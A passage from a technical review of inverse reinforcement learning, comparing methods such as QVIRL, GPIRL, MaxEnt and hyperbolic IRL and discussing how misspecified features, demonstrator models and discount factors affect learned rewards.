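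QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of the cells, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, QVIRL's policy scored 71 and ValueWalk's scored 75.

The larger tasks were Lunar Lander, a simulated highway and two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, in which the learner sees only images. The central idea still worked there, but Bajgar and colleagues had to change several parts of the method:

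- The exact sum over next states became a single observed next state. Suppose an action has a value of 5 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, one observation suggests a reward of 5 and another suggests −4, while the true reward is 0.5. Only many observations bring the estimate close to it.
- On the small boards, QVIRL compared its reward estimates with its prior assumptions in every cell. In the larger tasks it could do so only for a sample of situations, and the experimenters had to set a new parameter to balance this comparison against the fit to the demonstrations.
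- A separate prior for each cell was no longer possible. For the Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues designed a measure of similarity between images by hand and adjusted it for each game.

ValueWalk could not provide a reference for the larger tasks, so Bajgar and colleagues instead measured game scores and how well each method predicted new expert actions. On Lunar Lander and the highway, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, although every method reached it with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and 3 on the highway. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 points, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, which learns action values without a measure of uncertainty, and 19.1 for behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions.

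A method that learns no reward can therefore do almost as well in Pong, so QVIRL's score there is weak evidence about the reward it learned. QVIRL predicted expert actions much better than the other methods did, which suggests that its uncertainty estimates help. But the larger tasks have no equivalent of the test that made the gridworld result valuable, which was checking whether the intervals contain the true reward.

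Kalweit and colleagues' move from Objectworld to simulated lane changes had the same limitation. Their agent drove almost as fast as the expert and never broke the keep-right rule, but the program enforced that rule separately, so the agent's compliance isn't evidence that the learned reward worked. An agent trained for the same amount of time on the expert's true reward did much worse. Kalweit and colleagues suggest that the learned reward already contains information about long-term consequences. If so, it was useful because it differed from the true reward, as a shaped reward can be.

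### Which failures have researchers demonstrated?

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that no method can efficiently learn the full set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior when the state space is large or continuous. This holds even in a linear MDP, where transitions and rewards are linear in known features. The result does not rule out IRL in general, and the same paper gives an efficient algorithm for the easier task of judging whether a proposed reward is compatible with the demonstrations.

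Experiments also suggest that unknown transitions can determine whether a method works at all. In the robot experiments of *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), the demonstrations didn't include the expert's actions. Only two IRL methods ever succeeded when trained in the real world, and both learned a model of how the robot's situation changes. In simulation, the same two began to succeed two to three times earlier in training than the others. The model was not enough by itself, because a version that kept it but learned its reward and policy only from the robot's latest behaviour was less efficient and less stable.

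The rankings from Objectworld and Binaryworld could plausibly change in a larger world, but neither result shows that they would. GPIRL and DeepIRL both rely on exact expected visits, and noise in those visits might affect a Gaussian process and a neural network differently. Levine, Wulfmeier, Jin and their colleagues all supplied the transitions, so their experiments can't show whether it does. Xu and colleagues' finding about shorter horizons is also untested outside small grids.

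Experimenters could examine these questions while keeping the known reward. They could use the same 32 by 32 Objectworld and demonstrations, hide the transition table from the learner, and still score the result with the exact solver. They could then enlarge the board while keeping the number of paths fixed. The cause of any change in the ranking would be known, which is hard to achieve when the task, the features and the score all change at once.

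## Which results depend on being given the right features and the right model of the demonstrator?

The learner in Objectworld and Binaryworld receives the features that determine the reward, so it has to select and combine them but not discover them. Each method also makes an assumption about how the demonstrator makes mistakes, and in some experiments one method's assumption was exactly right while another's was not.

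### Learning from raw object positions

In one experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues removed the prepared features. For each cell, the network received only the objects in it on Objectworld or its colour on Binaryworld. The network had to derive everything else from the neighbouring cells.

The network had five layers, and the first two used convolutional filters of three by three cells. Such a filter computes a weighted sum over a cell and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Two of these layers in succession let the network take in a block of five by five cells. This is just enough for Objectworld if the bonus requires distances of less than 3 and less than 2. Let m₁ be the number of colour 1 objects in the five by five block and m₂ the number of colour 2 objects in the inner three by three block. Then

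A = 1 − max(0, 1 − m₁) and B = 1 − max(0, 1 − m₂)

equal 1 if the cell is near the colour and 0 otherwise, and the reward follows from A and B as before. The network can therefore express the rule, but with two colours it has to find it among 50 inputs instead of two distances. If a distance of exactly 3 also counts, some relevant objects lie outside the block and the network can't represent the rule exactly.

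The network needed more demonstrations than it did with the prepared features. With more demonstrations, its EVD approached the value it had reached with those features, which was in principle the limit.

The experiment shows that a network can replace distances computed by hand, but every object in its input was already labelled with its colour. The filters also had built in the correct assumptions that only nearby cells matter and that the same rule applies everywhere. A learner with a camera would have to recognise the objects first. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest training the network beforehand to compress and reconstruct unlabelled inputs, so that the demonstrations would be needed only to refine its features. They did not run GPIRL or linear MaxEnt on the raw input, since these methods work only with the features of a single cell.

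### When a relevant feature is missing

If an Objectworld learner receives the distances to all colours except outer colour 2, its features cannot explain why one cell near outer colour 1 may carry a bonus and another a penalty. A neural network or Gaussian process can at best memorise the two cells by their distances to the distractor colours, which does not help on a new board.

A linear learner will also misjudge the features it does have. The demonstrator spends much of its time in cells near both colours. The learner sees only that it stays near colour 1, so it is likely to give closeness to colour 1 a positive weight. If a fifth of the cells near colour 1 are also near colour 2, an agent that settles in a random cell near colour 1 earns an average of

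0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

per time step, or −6 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. It would have earned 0 by staying on empty ground.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover this case. Let the true reward be w·f + u·g, where g is the missing feature and u its weight. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations for f exactly can still lose

|u| · |μ_g(π_E) − μ_g(π)|

where μ_g is the feature expectation of g, π_E is the expert's policy and π the learner's. If g is a yes-or-no feature, this loss can reach |u|/(1 − γ), which is 100|u| with a discount factor of 0.99.

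*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) describes this as a mismatch between the worldviews of teacher and learner. It defines the teaching risk, which measures how bad a policy can be for the teacher when it looks optimal to the learner. If the risk is small, a learner that matches the supplied features is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible. The paper also gives an algorithm in which the teacher always explains the new feature that lowers the risk most, and this worked consistently better than explaining random features. But the teaching risk depends on the true reward, so only someone who already knows the reward can compute it.

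### Demonstrations drawn from the learner's own model

For the 2011 Objectworld tests, Levine and colleagues sampled the demonstrations from the MaxEnt policy. GPIRL and MaxEnt both assume the expert follows that policy, while FIRL assumes the expert always acts optimally.

The match gives GPIRL and MaxEnt useful information. If the demonstrator takes the better of two actions 73% of the time, a MaxEnt learner correctly infers how much better that action is, while a learner that assumes every observed action is optimal must conclude the two are equally good. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that a learner with the correct MaxEnt model is guaranteed to find a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can express the answer.

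The advantage affects the comparison between GPIRL and FIRL. It can't explain why GPIRL did better than linear MaxEnt, because both had the same correct model of the demonstrator.

In later experiments, the demonstrator did not match the learner's model. Wulfmeier and colleagues' demonstrator took a random action 30% of the time, regardless of how much the actions differed in value. If it drew these actions evenly from all five, it took the best action 76% of the time and each of the others 6%. Under the MaxEnt model, these frequencies imply a Q-value gap of log(0.76/0.06) = 2.5 in every cell, although the true gap may be 0.01 in one cell and 5 in another. DeepIRL and GPIRL still learned good rewards, so the MaxEnt model can tolerate this kind of error. EVD also partly hides the error, because it depends on which action is best and not on the size of the gap.

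### Human drivers on a simulated highway

The highway test partly answers the objection that GPIRL won because the tests favored it. The car could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The features described its speed, its lane, and its distances to the nearest cars, motorcycles, police and civilian vehicles. The reward was nonlinear in these features because high speed lowered it only near the police.

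Levine and colleagues first used synthetic demonstrations from the MaxEnt policy. With discrete features, GPIRL did only slightly better than FIRL and MaxEnt on the training highways, but much better on new ones. FIRL and MaxEnt had apparently found rewards that worked on the training highways but depended on the wrong features.

Levine and colleagues then used between 2 and 16 demonstrations from people, whose mistakes did not come from any formula. GPIRL again learned the reward closest to the intended one. Its scores were similar with human and synthetic demonstrations. They take this as a sign that the MaxEnt model describes human mistakes reasonably well. A second driving rule, which forbade high speeds in the right-hand lane, gave similar results.

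GPIRL's lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on artificial demonstrations. The test is weaker evidence about human mistakes in general, because the drivers were trying to follow a rule they knew. When such a driver brakes too late, the errors look fairly random. A driver who didn't know the rule would break it the same way every time, and a MaxEnt learner would learn a positive reward for speeding near police.

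### How much error in the model can a learner tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question mathematically. Let f be the learner's model of how a reward R leads to behaviour, and let g be the process that actually produces the behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is close enough to the true reward R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R̂ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

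A lemma makes the analysis much easier. If the demonstrator model f meets the chosen standard when it is correct, then it is robust to a different process g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some change t to the reward R that the standard treats as harmless.

The lemma applies to the optimality model, which FIRL and Ng and Russell's linear program use. Under the weaker standard, a harmless change keeps the optimal policies the same, so the model's prediction also stays the same. This means that g has to be identical to f, so the model allows no error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion under both standards.

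The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. Like Kalweit and colleagues' methods, it bases the action probabilities on the optimal action values Q*. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where β controls how reliable the demonstrator is. A harmless change can make the gaps between good and bad actions much larger or smaller, if the best actions remain the best. By the lemma, the model therefore tolerates demonstrators whose mistakes follow a very different pattern, as long as they take the best action most often and every action sometimes. Wulfmeier and colleagues' demonstrator meets this condition. Under the stricter standard, the model still tolerates a wrong value of β.

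The MaxEnt model lies between these two, according to *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). It differs from the Boltzmann-rational model because its soft values include a bonus for having several good options. This bonus can mislead a learner. Suppose a demonstrator can enter either a corridor that ends with a reward of 0.5 or a room with four exits that each give a reward of 1, with no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a β of 1 picks the room 62% of the time, because the difference in value is 0.5. A MaxEnt learner assumes that having four exits rather than one adds log 4 = 1.39 to the room's value. To match the 62%, it has to infer that each exit is worth 0.89 less than the end of the corridor. An agent that plans with this reward takes the corridor, although the room is better and the demonstrator usually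 chose it. The effect is probably weaker on Objectworld, where every cell offers the same five actions.

### Wrong discount factors and small differences in behaviour

Skalse and Abate found that none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The row of three cells from the section on EVD shows what can go wrong. The true reward is 0, 0 and 1, and the demonstrator plans with a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.8. With a potential Φ of 20 in C and 0 elsewhere, the learner could return the shaped reward

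r + 0.8Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a discount factor of 0.8, this reward is equivalent to the true one and explains the trip to C. With 0.9, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Every step that ends in C leaves a remainder of (0.8 − 0.9) × 20 = −2, which outweighs the true reward of 1, so an agent in B that plans with 0.9 never goes to C.

Different assumptions and aims may explain why this seems to contradict the finding of Xu and colleagues that a discount factor below the demonstrator's gave the best results on small grids. Xu and colleagues had limited data and focused on how well the learner matched the expert's actions. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and allow a separate reward for every move. The standard grid rewards depend only on the cell, which rules out the shaped reward in the example. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can go badly wrong without such restrictions, but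 it doesn't predict how much a wrong discount factor will worsen results on Objectworld.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* replaces the yes-or-no standards with the STARC distance between rewards. A model of the demonstrator is ε-robust to a process if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one when that process generates the behaviour. The paper concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

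This could happen because of the logarithm in the MaxEnt formulas. Suppose the correct reward and the assumed model predict that the demonstrator will take a bad action 1% of the time, but the demonstrator takes it only 0.1% of the time. The two policies look almost the same, but the learner will estimate the action's Q-value 2.3 too low relative to the others. This error is larger than the whole range of Objectworld's rewards when they run from −1 to 1.

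The 2024 study cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner can't recover both the reward and the demonstrator model from the same data just by preferring the simplest combination of the two. The learner needs some further assumption from outside the data.

### Twenty demonstrators who each know one shortcut

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, replaces the probabilistic model with a different assumption. For each demonstrator, somebody declares the largest amount by which its behaviour might fall short of optimal. The method then keeps only the rewards that satisfy

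(max over d of r·d) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

Here d_k lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, d ranges over the shares that any policy could produce, and ε_k is the declared limit. Each demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow. From this set, the method picks the reward that gives the average demonstrator the largest advantage over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

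In an example with two actions, one demonstrator takes the right action 99% of the time, and three others always take the wrong one. The right action makes up only about a quarter of all choices, so a MaxEnt learner that weights all four demonstrators equally infers that the wrong action is better. If the new method is given the information that the first demonstrator loses at most 0.01, it rules out every reward under which the wrong action is worth more than about 0.01 above the right one. The study proves that MaxEnt can keep a large error even when the data include a demonstrator arbitrarily close to optimal. Giving each demonstrator a fixed reliability based on its declared loss limit doesn't prevent this.

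The main experiment uses a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals. At a portal's entrance, a fifth action moves the agent to the portal's exit. Demonstrators ignore the portals they don't know and otherwise take the best route. In the first case, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two and so on, until the twentieth knows all of them. In the second case, each demonstrator knows one portal, and no two know the same one. Every demonstrator supplied 100 paths of 40 steps, and the scores are averages over 20 random maps:

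| Case | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge increases | New method | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Knowledge increases | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | New method | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

MaxEnt hardly improved in the second case because the demonstrators' mistakes were systematic. At each entrance, one demonstrator in 20 uses the portal and the other 19 walk past it. If they all pass the entrance equally often, portal use makes up 5% of the choices there, so the MaxEnt model fits it as a rare mistake. More paths of the same kind would only strengthen that inference. In the first case, at least half of the demonstrators know each of the first 11 portals, which may be why MaxEnt improved there.

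The scores in the table measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible policy under the learned reward, with a maximum of 1. They differ from EVD, which evaluates the learned policy under the true reward. A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of 0 in the table, which is one reason the new method's comparison with a poor baseline matters.

The new method also received more information than MaxEnt. The experimenters set its limit to 0.1 for every demonstrator and gave MaxEnt a single reliability setting of 1. If a declared limit is too low, the method may exclude the true reward. If the limits are unknown, the study suggests starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.

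In a second test, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The new method scored the correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for MaxEnt. A constant reward would get 50% on average, so MaxEnt had learned a reward that favored the mistakes.

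### Hyperbolic IRL on Objectworld

In October 2026, Rusu and colleagues kept the MaxEnt demonstrator but changed how the reward depends on the features. Hyperbolic IRL learns a point θ with one coordinate per feature, and the reward of a cell falls with the distance between its features φ and this point:

r = −½d², where cosh d = √(1 + ‖θ‖²) · √(1 + ‖φ‖²) − θ·φ

The distance d is measured in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from a centre. The formula is for a curvature of −1, but Rusu and colleagues also tried other curvatures.

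With ordinary straight-line distance, the reward would be −½ Σ (φₖ − θₖ)², a sum of separate functions of each feature. No such sum can express Objectworld's rule. The hyperbolic version can come surprisingly close with equally few parameters. Suppose the only features are the distances to colours 1 and 2, and the learned point is (1, 0):

| Distance to colour 1 | Distance to colour 2 | True reward | Hyperbolic reward |
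|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1.30 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −3.10 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | −3.73 |

Being near colour 1 is better when colour 2 is close and worse when colour 2 is far, which matches the rule. The four cells are also in the right order, except that the two middle ones should be equal.

Rusu and colleagues compared their method with linear MaxEnt, DeepIRL and the straight-line version on 32 by 32 boards with 50 objects. Both hyperbolic versions had a lower EVD than the others on the original boards and on four new layouts. A curvature of −4 worked best as the number of demonstrations grew. The hyperbolic versions also performed best as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50. To keep training from stalling, Rusu and colleagues left out a factor that shrinks towards zero for cells far from θ, so the method only approximately maximises the MaxEnt probability.

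The comparison doesn't include GPIRL. Rusu and colleagues also varied the number of objects rather than the number of colours. More colours would be a harder test for their method, because a feature whose coordinate in θ is zero still contributes to ‖φ‖. Every distractor therefore affects the reward, whereas GPIRL can learn to ignore distractors.

### Museum visitors and a different score

For the museum test, Rusu and colleagues divided the gallery floor into cells 0.3 metres wide. The features were the distances to the 13 exhibits and the visitor's two position coordinates. They trained on 18 of the 26 paths, used 4 to check the settings and kept 4 for the final test.

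The evaluation compared each test path with ten simulated walks from the same starting point, because there was no true reward from which to compute an EVD. Hyperbolic IRL with a curvature of −4 had the lowest error both on average and at the final point. It used only 15 parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepIRL.

The new score measures prediction instead of lost reward, so the learned reward can be badly wrong even when the path error is low. For example, a reward table made of the logarithms of the visitors' action probabilities, like the one from Cao and colleagues' formula, would reproduce their walks perfectly but would not identify any goal.

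A correct reward doesn't guarantee the best score. If visitors choose with equal probability among three parallel routes 4 metres apart, a model with exactly these probabilities predicts a route that is on average 3.6 metres from the real one, because it often picks a different route. A model that always predicts the middle route is only 2.7 metres away on average, although it is wrong about two thirds of the visitors. The distance at the final point is also a weak measure, because all the visitors in the analysis returned to where they had started, so a simulated visitor who never moved would score almost perfectly. With only four test paths, small differences between methods could be due to chance.

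The interactions between exhibits offer some evidence beyond the path errors. Only the hyperbolic rewards showed them clearly, but this is partly because the formula produces interactions even when θ is zero. The pattern of the interactions is more informative. Across the 78 pairs of exhibits, the strength of the interaction correlated at 0.52 with how closely the same visitors approached both exhibits, and at 0.54 after adjusting for the distance between the exhibits. For DeepIRL, the unadjusted correlation was 0.21.

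The 78 pairs are not independent, because they involve only 13 exhibits. Rusu and colleagues therefore shuffled the exhibit labels 10,000 times and found that a correlation as strong as 0.52 was still unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). They acknowledge that this doesn't correct for each visitor contributing to many pairs. The result suggests that the learned reward reflects a real pattern in the visits, but visitors may approach two exhibits for reasons other than a joint preference, such as the route through the room.

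Moving the exhibits and predicting the routes of new visitors would be a stronger test. A reward based on the exhibits should still predict routes in the new arrangement, while a description of the old routes should fail. The two position features could make the learned reward fail too, because they let the model learn which parts of the room people used instead of what drew them there.
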